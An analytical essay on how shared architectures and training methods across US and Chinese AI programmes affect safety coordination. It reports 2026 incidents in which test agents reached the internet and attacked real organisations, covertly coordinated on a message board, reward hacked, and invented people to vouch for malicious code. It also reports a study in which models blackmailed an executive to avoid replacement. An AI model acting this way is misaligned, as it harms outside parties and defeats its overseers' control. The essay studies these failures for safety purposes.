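# Do shared technical paradigms across rival AI programmes help or hinder safety coordination?

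## What rival AI programmes have in common, and what coordination on safety means

As far as outsiders can tell, nearly all of the most capable AI systems of 2026 share a basic design and training method. Their developers start with a transformer, a network design that Google engineers published in 2017. It uses a mechanism called attention to relate each part of an input to the others. Developers train the model to predict trillions of words of text, then improve it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google work this way in the United States, as do DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu in China. These companies compete for customers, staff and chips, and both governments treat AI as a strategic matter.

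A programme here is an organised effort, run by a company or backed by a state, to build the most capable AI. Its technical paradigm is the combination of architecture, training method, data and hardware it uses to build its systems. The question is whether a shared paradigm makes it easier or harder for rival programmes to deal with the dangers of what they build.

Shared technology can help rivals coordinate on safety by letting them recognise each other's problems. A company that learns of a flaw in a competitor's model can look for the same flaw in its own, using the same tests, and the two can agree on terms that mean the same thing to both. But shared technology can also make their systems fail together, so that when one goes wrong, no different system is left to catch the error. How much each effect matters depends on which parts of the technology the rivals share.

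### Coordination, common failures and correlated failures

Safety coordination means rivals acting on shared safety goals, in parallel or jointly. In the least demanding form, one company publishes a weakness it has found and another checks its own models for it, without any contact between them. Companies can also test each other's systems, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, or adopt the same threshold for what counts as dangerous. The most demanding form is a binding agreement between states, with a way to check that each side complies. Rivals don't have to like each other to do any of this, and they can keep competing.

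An agreement has to specify which systems it covers, and whether the rivals share a paradigm affects which rules will work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what a system can do, with no fixed threshold for size or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). A capability-based rule still applies if one side switches to an entirely different design. A compute threshold is easier to state and measure, but it works only while both sides get roughly the same capability from the same amount of compute. The paper's definition also leaves out military uses, a large omission when the rivals are states.

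A common failure mode is a kind of failure that appears in systems from several programmes, whether or not at the same time. Correlated failure is narrower. It means that systems fail on the same cases more often than they would if they failed independently. For example, if two neighbours own cars of different makes, a flat battery is a common failure mode because it can happen to either car, even if one battery goes flat in March and the other in October. The similarity helps here, since one neighbour can tell the other what to look for and offer a jump start. If both batteries die on the same freezing morning, the failures are correlated, and neither car can start the other.

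Suppose each car fails to start on 10 mornings a year. With independent failures, the chance that both fail on a given morning is (10/365)², which works out at about once in three or four years. If cold is the only cause and strikes both alike, it happens on 10 mornings every year. For AI systems A and B the condition is the same:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ fail}) > P(A \text{ fails}) \times P(B \text{ fails})$$

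Two AI systems may face the same question, task or attack, and both may fail. Researchers have found that language models from different companies fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, though the size of this excess varies a good deal with the task and the models. Knowing only that two models share a failure mode is not enough to work out how often they fail together.

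### What outsiders can compare

A paradigm has several layers, and two programmes can match on one and differ on another. The chips are the bottom layer. The architecture (the layout of the network), the training data and the training method sit above them, and software and tools connect these to the chips. The outermost layer is the set-up in which agents run. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps.

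Chinese companies publish much more about these layers than the leading American companies do. They release most of their strong models as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, along with long technical reports. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, and the leading American companies have mostly continued to withhold such details. Google has confirmed that recent Gemini models are transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, and OpenAI's own open-weight models of August 2025 have the same structure. Anthropic has not published the architecture of Claude. A detailed comparison therefore has to rely on the American models that come with documentation, above all Nvidia's. It is reasonable to infer that the leading closed models share the broad design of these documented models, but the evidence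 that they share the details is weak.

### Architecture

The clearest common feature is the mixture-of-experts layer. It splits part of the network into many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them, so the model can store a great deal while computing with only a fraction of its parameters at each step. Six reports from 2026 describe such layers: *GLM-5* from Zhipu and Tsinghua University, *DeepSeek-V4* from DeepSeek, *Kimi K3* from Moonshot, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* from Alibaba's Qwen team, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* from the American chip maker Nvidia, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, which presents a Korean "sovereign" model. The French company Mistral also uses them in Mistral Large 3.

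| Report | Country | Total parameters | Active per token | Active share | How the layers handle earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GLM-5* | China | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5% | sparse attention, taken from DeepSeek |
| *DeepSeek-V4* (Pro) | China | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3% | compressed and sparse attention |
| *Kimi K3* | China | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 4% | Kimi Delta Attention, with full-attention layers |
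| *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Flash) | China | 125 billion | 6 billion | 5% | three recurrent layers to one attention layer |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | US | 550 billion | 55 billion | 10% | Mamba layers, with some attention layers |
| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | South Korea | 250 billion | 15 billion | 6% | three linear layers to one attention layer |

The designs differ most in the last column. The original form of attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Ten times the text therefore requires a hundred times the comparisons. This takes a great deal of computation for agents, which may read hundreds of thousands of tokens in one job. One remedy is sparse attention, in which a lightweight "indexer" first scores the earlier text and the full comparison then covers only the best-scoring parts. The other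 is a hybrid network, which replaces most attention layers with layers that compress everything so far into a fixed-size memory, and keeps a few attention layers for looking up exact details.

Good teams disagree about which remedy is better. Zhipu's engineers took a finished 9-billion-parameter transformer, converted half of its layers to Gated DeltaNet (one of the compressing designs) and trained it further. Its score at 128,000 tokens fell from 75 to 64 on RULER, a test of finding facts in long texts, and they chose DeepSeek's sparse attention for *GLM-5*. The Qwen team trained three 25-billion-parameter models from scratch, on 480 billion tokens each. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 53.8 over nine benchmarks, against 49.9 for full attention. These results are compatible because converting a finished network is a different job from training a new one. Qwen then combined the two remedies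 by using a form of sparse attention in the remaining attention layers.

*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most systematic evidence on whether hybrids still belong to the transformer family. It calculates the share of layers with access to the whole text in each of 140 models released between July 2023 and May 2026. Sixty-one were hybrids. In the median hybrid, one layer in six had full access, and in 57% of hybrids the share was between one in twelve and one in four. The compressing layers came in at least sixteen varieties from at least seven organisations. Chen and colleagues think that different parts are filling the same two roles, a compressed memory and an exact index, but they call the wider claim, that the industry is converging, a conjecture. All of their census data would look the same if companies had simply moved to whatever was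 cheapest to run at acceptable quality.

The reason matters less for safety than the result, a shared basic design with interchangeable parts. Methods that treat a model as a black box should transfer easily, but those that depend on the exact form of attention may need rework, possibly even between two Chinese companies. New versions can rearrange the parts and keep the basic design. For example, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) divides the network into a 20-layer encoder and a 20-layer decoder so that most of a prompt can skip the second half of the computation, but it is still a mixture-of-experts transformer that writes one token at a time.

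### Data and training method

The public part of the training data probably overlaps heavily. Nvidia uses web crawls (about 49% of the tokens in the first phase of training), GitHub code, Wikipedia, academic texts and Reddit, and its data includes Chinese text. Zhipu lists web pages, code-hosting platforms, books and papers, and uses Wikipedia entries to train the filter that picks out useful pages. The totals are of the same order of magnitude, at 20 trillion tokens for Nvidia, 28.5 trillion for GLM-5, and 32 to 33 trillion for the two DeepSeek models. But these lists don't show which documents each company used, and user conversations, licensed material and model-written text could differ a lot between companies. Outsiders can't measure the overlap for the closed models.

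Training methods have moved closer in the last two years. The programmes with published recipes all train on text first and then apply reinforcement learning, much of it on checkable tasks, meaning tasks whose answers a program can grade, such as a maths problem with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, shows how little machinery this takes. The model writes a group of G answers to one question, a checker gives each answer a reward r, and training pushes answer i up or down according to

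$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely, and no person has to grade them.

The companies also combine different skills in one model in similar ways. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, agent work and other fields, then merging them into one. The final model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists would have given to each token. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes nearly the same procedure, and both companies used more than ten specialist teachers. Zhipu runs its reinforcement learning in stages (reasoning, then agent tasks, then general behaviour) and uses a related form of distillation so that later stages don't erase what the model learned in earlier ones.

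The methods look less settled for tasks where no program can grade the answer. DeepSeek writes scoring guides and has the model being trained judge its own answers, while also training it to judge better. Nvidia released a separate judging model for its training from human preferences. This difference matters more for safety than most architectural differences, because honesty and harmlessness are hard to check by program. With DeepSeek's method in particular, the model could learn to judge itself leniently.

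### Software and the set-up for agents

Rival AI programmes share much of their software. DeepSeek and Qwen both write their fast low-level code in TileLang, an open programming language for AI chips, instead of using standard operators from PyTorch, the framework that began at Meta. Moonshot contributed the code for serving K3 to vLLM, an open-source program for running models. Nvidia's engineers also used vLLM to measure the speed of rival models. Google is more of an exception, with its own chips and software framework.

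An agent's model runs inside a harness, a program that passes it instructions, executes the commands it writes and returns the results. According to Moonshot's announcement of K3 (Kimi, 2026), the company ran K3 inside Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, on several benchmarks and inside its own, Kimi Code, on others. It ran OpenAI's models in OpenAI's harness, Codex. A Chinese model can therefore operate inside an American company's product with the same tools and permissions as that company's own model.

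Moonshot warns that K3's output can become very unstable if the harness fails to hand back the model's earlier reasoning. It also admits that K3 is prone to "excessive proactiveness", meaning it may make decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous, and advises developers to set tighter limits in the prompt or an instruction file. Part of the safety work therefore falls to whoever runs the harness. Because several companies' models use the same harnesses, a good restriction written for one model is at least worth trying on the others, but a flaw in a harness would expose all of them.

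### Channels that keep the programmes alike

Techniques spread between rival programmes mostly through open publication, and ideas travel in both directions between American and Chinese developers. In 2024, Meta researchers published a way of training models to predict several tokens at once, which DeepSeek, Zhipu, Qwen and Nvidia now use. The same year, the American researcher Keller Jordan and his collaborators released the Muon training algorithm. Moonshot showed in 2025 that Muon worked at large scale, and DeepSeek, Qwen and Zhipu have since adopted it. DeepSeek credits OpenAI for a way of capping extreme values inside the network, which helped to keep the V4 training runs stable. Moonshot's K3 has an expert layer called Stable LatentMoE, a name that closely follows Nvidia's LatentMoE. In the other direction, Nvidia compares its own expert layers with the fine-grained design that DeepSeek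 introduced.

Adopting a rival's design can take very little extra training. When Zhipu switched its finished base model to DeepSeek's sparse attention, the main adaptation took 20 billion tokens, compared with the 943.7 billion DeepSeek had used. Those 20 billion were less than a thousandth of GLM-5's total training tokens. When switching is this easy, a company has little reason to keep its own design for long after a rival publishes a better one. The closed American companies can also read all of these reports, but only their own staff know whether they have adopted any of the Chinese designs.

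Open weights allow a more direct kind of copying. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for British and Welsh use that started from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Its developers added about 712 million tokens of training data, whereas a pre-training run uses tens of trillions. Records of agents working at a computer terminal made up 596 million of the added tokens, and the rest included Welsh legislation, proceedings of the Welsh parliament and Welsh conversations. A model like this has a national name and purpose, but it inherits its network and nearly all of its knowledge from the original model, and it may well inherit flaws that neither developer knows about. Upstage's Solar Open 2 is much more independent, because only about 2.3% of its parameters began as copies, and those came from its own predecessor.

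Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely use it with their own models, as DeepSeek does with its specialists, but it also links rivals. Nvidia used Alibaba's Qwen3 models to write or rework a good part of the new training data for Nemotron 3 Ultra, including factual questions, 5.4 million summaries of court cases and questions about contracts. A Qwen3 model also supplied the step-by-step reasoning for a dataset of moral scenarios, so an American model learned some of its moral reasoning from examples that a Chinese model wrote. Nvidia documents this openly, and Alibaba publishes those models' weights for others to use. Other cases are disputed. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid, but it didn't publish the evidence.

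People also carry methods with them when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and American companies have hired heavily from each other since. The links between the United States and China are older. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) mentions in passing the careers of several leading Chinese scientists. Zhang Yaqin co-founded Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia before he became president of Baidu and later a dean at Tsinghua University, and Harry Shum was an executive vice president at Microsoft before he took a senior academic post at Peking University. The effect of these moves is hard to quantify, but it probably matters most for what companies don't publish.

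### Chips and export controls

Chips are the layer where the two countries differ most, largely because of policy. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the strongest AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with weaker versions for the Chinese market, including the H800 and later the H20, while Chinese companies developed their own chips. Moonshot ran some of its K3 tests on H20 chips instead of the stronger H100 chips that the official versions call for. It also tested K3 on writing code for processors from a second vendor, which it doesn't name.

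Chinese developers now prepare their models for domestic chips from the start. Zhipu reports that it adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese platforms, including Huawei's Ascend. DeepSeek tested its scheme for spreading experts over many processors on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware, but released only the Nvidia version of the code. Neither report shows that the developer trained its models on Chinese chips, which is much harder than running finished models on them.

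Hardware does affect the layers above it. According to *GLM-5*, the number of attention heads (the parallel units in an attention layer) in the older DeepSeek-V3 suited the H800 but not other chips. Zhipu cut the number by a third and made each head larger. DeepSeek's scheme for spreading experts across processors runs communication between processors at the same time as computation, so slower connections do less harm. Slower connections were what distinguished the H800 from the chip that American companies could buy. Export controls may thus have pushed Chinese teams towards thrifty designs. If so, the controls made rival programmes more similar, contrary to what one would first expect, because DeepSeek published those designs and others could copy them.

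American companies don't all use the same chips either. Google trains Gemini on its own processors, and Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Their models still behave much alike, which suggests that different chips alone don't make a different paradigm. The differences in hardware matter more for inspectors, who would need tools for each kind of chip.

### Does China follow another path?

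A common objection is that China is taking a different approach to AI from the United States. Hannas and colleagues make the strongest documented case for this in a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They argue that American companies have committed nearly all their efforts to large language models, leaving the West with a research "monoculture". China also funds language models, but it backs other routes to general AI as well, most prominently brain-inspired AI, which imitates the workings of nerve cells more closely, and embodied AI, which learns by acting in the physical world, usually through a robot.

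Much of their evidence consists of statements by senior scientists. The bluntest critic is Zhu Song-Chun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. He compares the achievements of China's language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Zhu calls the dominant method "big data, small task" because it uses enormous amounts of text to do narrow things. He wants "small data, big task" systems, which would learn from little experience to handle open-ended situations, as a child does, and would understand cause and effect and have values of their own. Zeng Yi, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is building a platform based on spiking neural networks, whose units communicate through the timing of brief pulses.

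Official documents also show interest in alternatives to language models. A vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences called in March 2024 for exploring general AI by multiple paths, and a month later Beijing's Haidian district, home to about 1,300 AI companies, issued a three-year plan for embodied AI. But in the relevant part of the city of Beijing's May 2023 policy statement, four of the five items are about language models and only one is about new paths.

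The academic evidence is weaker than it first looks. Hannas and colleagues collected 78 papers by searching for general AI together with language models, dropped 15 as off topic and picked 24 of the remaining 63 as examples of Chinese research on the shortcomings of language models. The list includes an embodied agent for three-dimensional worlds. It also includes papers on adapting language models to specialised fields and tuning them at lower cost, which improve the dominant paradigm rather than replace it. This kind of search shows that Chinese researchers take the weaknesses seriously, but it can't measure how much money or computing power goes to the alternatives.

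Tang Jie, one of the scientists whom Hannas and colleagues quote, argues that human-level AI needs a body in the world and that brain research could inspire it. He also founded Zhipu, which released GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts transformer, a year after the Hannas study appeared. Other leading Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, have also built mixture-of-experts transformers. Tang's position is consistent, since one can think that language models won't suffice and still build the best one available. But it means that scientists' scepticism about language models is a poor predictor of what their companies will deploy.

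Lu Chuanying, who studies the international governance of cyberspace at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), makes a Chinese version of the claim in *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). He describes an American "model-centric path", which concentrates resources in a few companies to build ever more capable models, and a Chinese "general-purpose infrastructure path", which spreads computing power, data and applications through the economy under state coordination. He thinks the American approach produces breakthroughs faster but is more likely to lock itself into one technical route. He considers the Chinese approach more stable but harder to coordinate, with breakthroughs that are harder to time.

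Lu's contrast is about institutions and doesn't imply that the networks differ, since a state could spread transformers through its factories as easily as any other technology. He also notes that China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of artificial general intelligence, whereas Hannas and colleagues treat general AI as a goal of the state and quote the Beijing document that names it. The difference may depend partly on whether one reads national strategy or municipal plans. It matters for safety coordination because two governments that don't agree on what they are racing to build will find it hard to agree on where to stop.

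China therefore has a separate path in research policy and in how the state wants to use AI, but not in the frontier models that exist in late 2026. That could change if progress in language models stalls and one of the other routes succeeds, and China might then be better prepared than the United States. Any agreement the two countries had written around transformers would then cover the wrong systems.

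### Alternatives in the West

Western researchers also pursue other designs, so CSET somewhat exaggerates the monoculture. Lu cites the dispute between Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind over whether large models can lead to general AI. LeCun prefers world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change and can then plan by predicting the results of possible actions. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, let robot arms pick up and move objects that had not appeared in training. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, generates scenes that a user can explore for a few minutes. These are real results in robotics and simulation, but neither system can replace a language model in office work or programming.

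Diffusion language models are closer to the mainstream. A normal language model writes from left to right, one token at a time. A diffusion model starts with masked or scrambled text and improves all positions together over several passes, which can be much faster. Google showed an experimental version, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025, and the American start-up Inception sells one called Mercury. Most of these models use a transformer, so they depart from the paradigm much more in how they are trained and generate text than in their architecture.

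State-space models, which keep only a compressed memory of what they have read, have had the largest effect on systems in use, but they have a serious weakness on their own. In data gathered by Chen and colleagues, xLSTM-7B, a network with compressed memory and no attention, scores about 20 on the RULER test, while Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary transformer of similar size, scores 77. Hybrids, which combine compressed memory with attention, have published scores between 84 and 95, although most of them are far larger models. In an experiment that used the same base model throughout, conversation scores rose from 5.64 to 7.32 out of 10 as the share of attention layers rose from none to one half. Developers have therefore adopted hybrids. Nvidia's largest open model now uses Mamba layers for most of the reading and attention for exact recall, and designs from Alibaba, Moonshot and Upstage follow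 the same pattern with other compressing layers.

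## How a failure in one programme becomes visible to the others

If rival programmes train similar models in similar ways, a failure in one is evidence about the others. That evidence is useful only if the other programmes hear about the failure, see that it could apply to them and check. This process takes five steps, and a shared paradigm helps with some far more than others.

1. Someone notices the failure. A shared design does almost nothing for this step, which depends on alarms, logs and people paying attention.
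2. The company publishes enough detail for others to test for the same fault. A shared design makes the account easier to follow, because readers at other companies run the same kind of training and the same kind of tests. Whether the company publishes at all is a legal and commercial decision.
3. A rival runs the test on its own models or searches its own records. Similarity helps most here. Companies whose agents write out their reasoning and issue commands as text keep similar logs, so they can look for the same signs.
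4. The rival reports what it found. Admitting a fault probably costs less once a competitor has admitted the same one.
5. Companies and governments settle on a common name and a common test for the failure, and rules can then refer to them. This works only if the failures are alike enough to fit one definition.

In the summer of 2026, several companies found that their agents had attacked real organisations. They published enough detail for readers to trace and date most of these steps.

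### The incidents of 2026

Before releasing a model, companies test how well it could carry out a cyberattack. In a common test, the capture-the-flag exercise, an agent has to break into a fictional network and find hidden information. Testers normally run the exercise in a sandbox, a computing environment with no connection to outside systems, and switch off the filters that would block hacking in the released product.

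OpenAI's case was the largest. It started during training, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in an internal software store. Within weeks agents were using the store as a message board and had found ways to reach the internet. An internal team saw signs of both in late May, but the managers who handled an outage of the store in early July didn't know what those signs meant. Staff rebuilt the store, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and from 10 July they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, hoping to find answers to their test there. Outside investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking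 incident* (2026).

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs what happened next from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI's staff asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials, heard that it had already done so, and realised that their own agents were the attackers. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

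Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed on 30 July. In all three cases, Claude models reached the internet during exercises built by the contractor Irregular and then broke into real organisations. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Opus 4.7 took login details and several hundred rows of data from a company whose name matched the fictional target, and it carried on after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it worked out that the target was real. In September Anthropic added a fourth case, which it had missed in its first search.

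The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of problem because it had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer rejected the code.

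On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from the contractor's test environment and attacked a real website, as OpenAI reported soon afterwards. The Information then broke the story that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, according to Fortune (2026). Meta confirmed this in a statement that Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) dates to 5 August. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and wouldn't tell NPR (2026) what else its model had done.

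| Case | When agents acted | Who noticed, and when | Disclosure | Delay from event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 10–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 19 July | 21 July, by OpenAI | about 11 days |
| Anthropic's first three cases | from April | Anthropic, 24 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | Anthropic, August | September | about 8 months |
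| AISI's tests | 25–28 July | AISI, 28 July | 4 August | 7 to 10 days |

Once a company or institute knew what had happened, it usually published within about a week. Most of the delay came before that, when nobody was looking for the failure. The table makes OpenAI look faster than it was, since about eight weeks passed between when someone at OpenAI first saw the message board and the announcement.

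### Whether one disclosure led to the next

Anthropic began reviewing its records in response to OpenAI's disclosure, according to its July post and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later. The review started on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and found all three cases by the next day. The earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. The Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the cases.

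Anthropic's figures support Casar's point. The company searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had attacked a real organisation. If its staff had read 1,000 of those runs at random, they would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. The company had been reviewing only samples of most evaluations, after they had finished. It found the six because it knew from OpenAI's disclosure what to search for.

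The news then spread through the contractor, Irregular, which Anthropic notified on 27 July. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that after working with one customer, the company reviewed all the relevant logs, and that the problem involved several customers. Two days after Anthropic's notice, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models were involved. Neither company says so, but it is reasonable to infer that OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July led to OpenAI learning, eight days later, of a second failure of its own. Meta may have learned the same way, but it hasn't said. AISI found its case independently, when a general security alarm flagged unusual traffic leaving its systems.

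Besides searching its records, Anthropic built simulated tests from its own incidents and other companies', including one based on parts of the Hugging Face attack. In the test modelled on Anthropic's own worst case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thanked OpenAI for publishing the details, and released a transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could do similar work. This is how step three should go between rivals, and it needed no contact beyond reading each other's publications.

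The quality of what companies publish varies. OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked on its premises for a total of six days. OpenAI asked them to cover only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the weeks in May and June when OpenAI missed the early signs, which may be the part a rival most needs to study. Anthropic's later agreement with METR runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and covers records from outside the period of the incidents. Security experts criticised Irregular in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*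 for not saying how many incidents there had been in total.

### Naming the failure

Nobody has yet published a definition under which all the cases would count as the same failure. AISI writes of "unsanctioned" behaviour. The security expert Bruce Schneier had been calling it "genie behavior" (Schneier, 2026, *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*). Anthropic identified "motivated reasoning" and recklessness in August, and by September it was calling the first "biased reasoning". OpenAI listed four patterns: reward hacking (getting a high score by means the designers didn't intend), persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Some of these overlap. OpenAI's persistence and Anthropic's recklessness, for example, both describe an agent that will do harm rather than give up on a task.

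Public records are also inconsistent. The incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, uses AI to write its summaries. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) treats the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases at Irregular as one incident. Two further entries cover Meta alone. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) reports that the model modified another company's systems, whereas OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports that no damage occurred. Someone using this database could count one incident or three, and could conclude that harm did or did not occur.

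This will matter once companies are required to report incidents. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. Such a law has to define what companies must disclose. If it required disclosure only of sandbox escapes, it would cover the Hugging Face attack but miss AISI's case, where the agents had permission to use the internet. Official channels for states to report incidents to each other would need the same definitions.

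### An earlier warning from China

The first well-documented case of this kind came from China, where a team affiliated with Alibaba published a technical report at the end of 2025 on an agent called ROME. While the team was training ROME with reinforcement learning, the cloud provider's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The researchers first suspected an ordinary intrusion or a misconfiguration, but then matched the alerts to times when the agent was running commands. Without being told to, it had opened a connection to an outside machine and used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency.

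The Chinese team behind ROME took the second step by describing the failure in an open report, in English. They blamed reinforcement learning and added training data to discourage such behaviour. But the account was a short passage in a long paper about training infrastructure, and the English-language press picked it up only in March 2026. Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure, not ROME's, prompted its search. Anthropic's earliest known incident took place in January, within weeks of the ROME report. A search prompted by that report might have found the incident months sooner.

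The warning about ROME probably had so little effect because it was hard to find and nothing obliged anyone to look for it. Technical differences can't explain this, since ROME is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to use tools, as its American counterparts are, and American researchers read Chinese technical reports closely when they want better attention layers or training algorithms. By contrast, a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that nearly every AI developer uses, made headlines.

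### Tests that cover several companies' models

AI programmes can learn about a rival's faults by testing its models, as well as from accidents. Most leading models accept and return text, so anyone with ordinary access can give them all the same scenario.

In June 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. In the best-known scenario, the model manages a fictional company's email and learns that an executive plans to replace it at the end of the day and is having an affair. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times for each model. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic called the behaviour "agentic misalignment" and released the code, so other developers could run the same test.

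The study shows a common failure mode across companies and countries, but its percentages don't measure how often models would do this in real use, because Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways of protecting itself. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed 55% of the time when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it stated that it was in a test. The 55% rate is more worrying, but the result depends heavily on how the model interprets its situation, an issue that came up again in the 2026 incidents.

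OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. Each ran its own tests with some of the other's safeguards relaxed. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini refused much less and made more errors. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse than Claude models did. Each company could probably have found these things out alone, but the exchange showed each where its rival had struck a different balance between answering and refusing. It also showed that direct competitors could test each other's models without much trouble.

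In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, evaluated 18 models from Chinese and foreign developers in seven areas, including cyberattacks, deception, self-replication and persuasion. For each area it set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models crossed the yellow lines for self-replication or deception. The method matters more here than the scores, which newer models have made out of date. The institute ran the same tests on American and Chinese models and judged them by the same thresholds, without seeing how they were built.

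Anthropic automated the approach in October 2025 with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model plays out test scenarios with another. Its first trial covered 14 models and 111 scenarios. AISI also tested several models on the same task in July 2026. Mythos 5 acted against outside parties in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. Later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent and the exact ratio deserves little weight. Even so, models that probably share a broad design can clearly differ a lot on the same task.

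### Which layer the failures came from

The shared contractor accounts for part of the pattern. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models had all compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Irregular says the trouble came from a single scenario, whose fictional company shared its name with a real website. That fits the OpenAI case and one of Anthropic's, but Anthropic describes three different scenarios for its first three incidents. Either way, the common cause was one supplier's mistake with its internet settings, which affected competitors that had no technical link beyond buying the same service. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that Irregular's website also listed Google as a customer.

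Irregular's mistake gave the models access to the internet, but it doesn't explain why they attacked what they found there. The Record separates the cases at Irregular from the Hugging Face attack and AISI's tests, in which Irregular played no part. ROME had nothing to do with Irregular either, so something about the agents must have contributed.

Training is the best-supported candidate. OpenAI reports that complex forms of cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, and that training then reinforced them. Hard or impossible tasks made this worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in the test the agents were taking, but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. AISI also found that some of its agents wrongly believed they couldn't solve the task within the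 rules, though others broke the rules even when they had what they needed. An agent that has learned to keep going until it gets a reward will behave badly when it has no honest way to get one.

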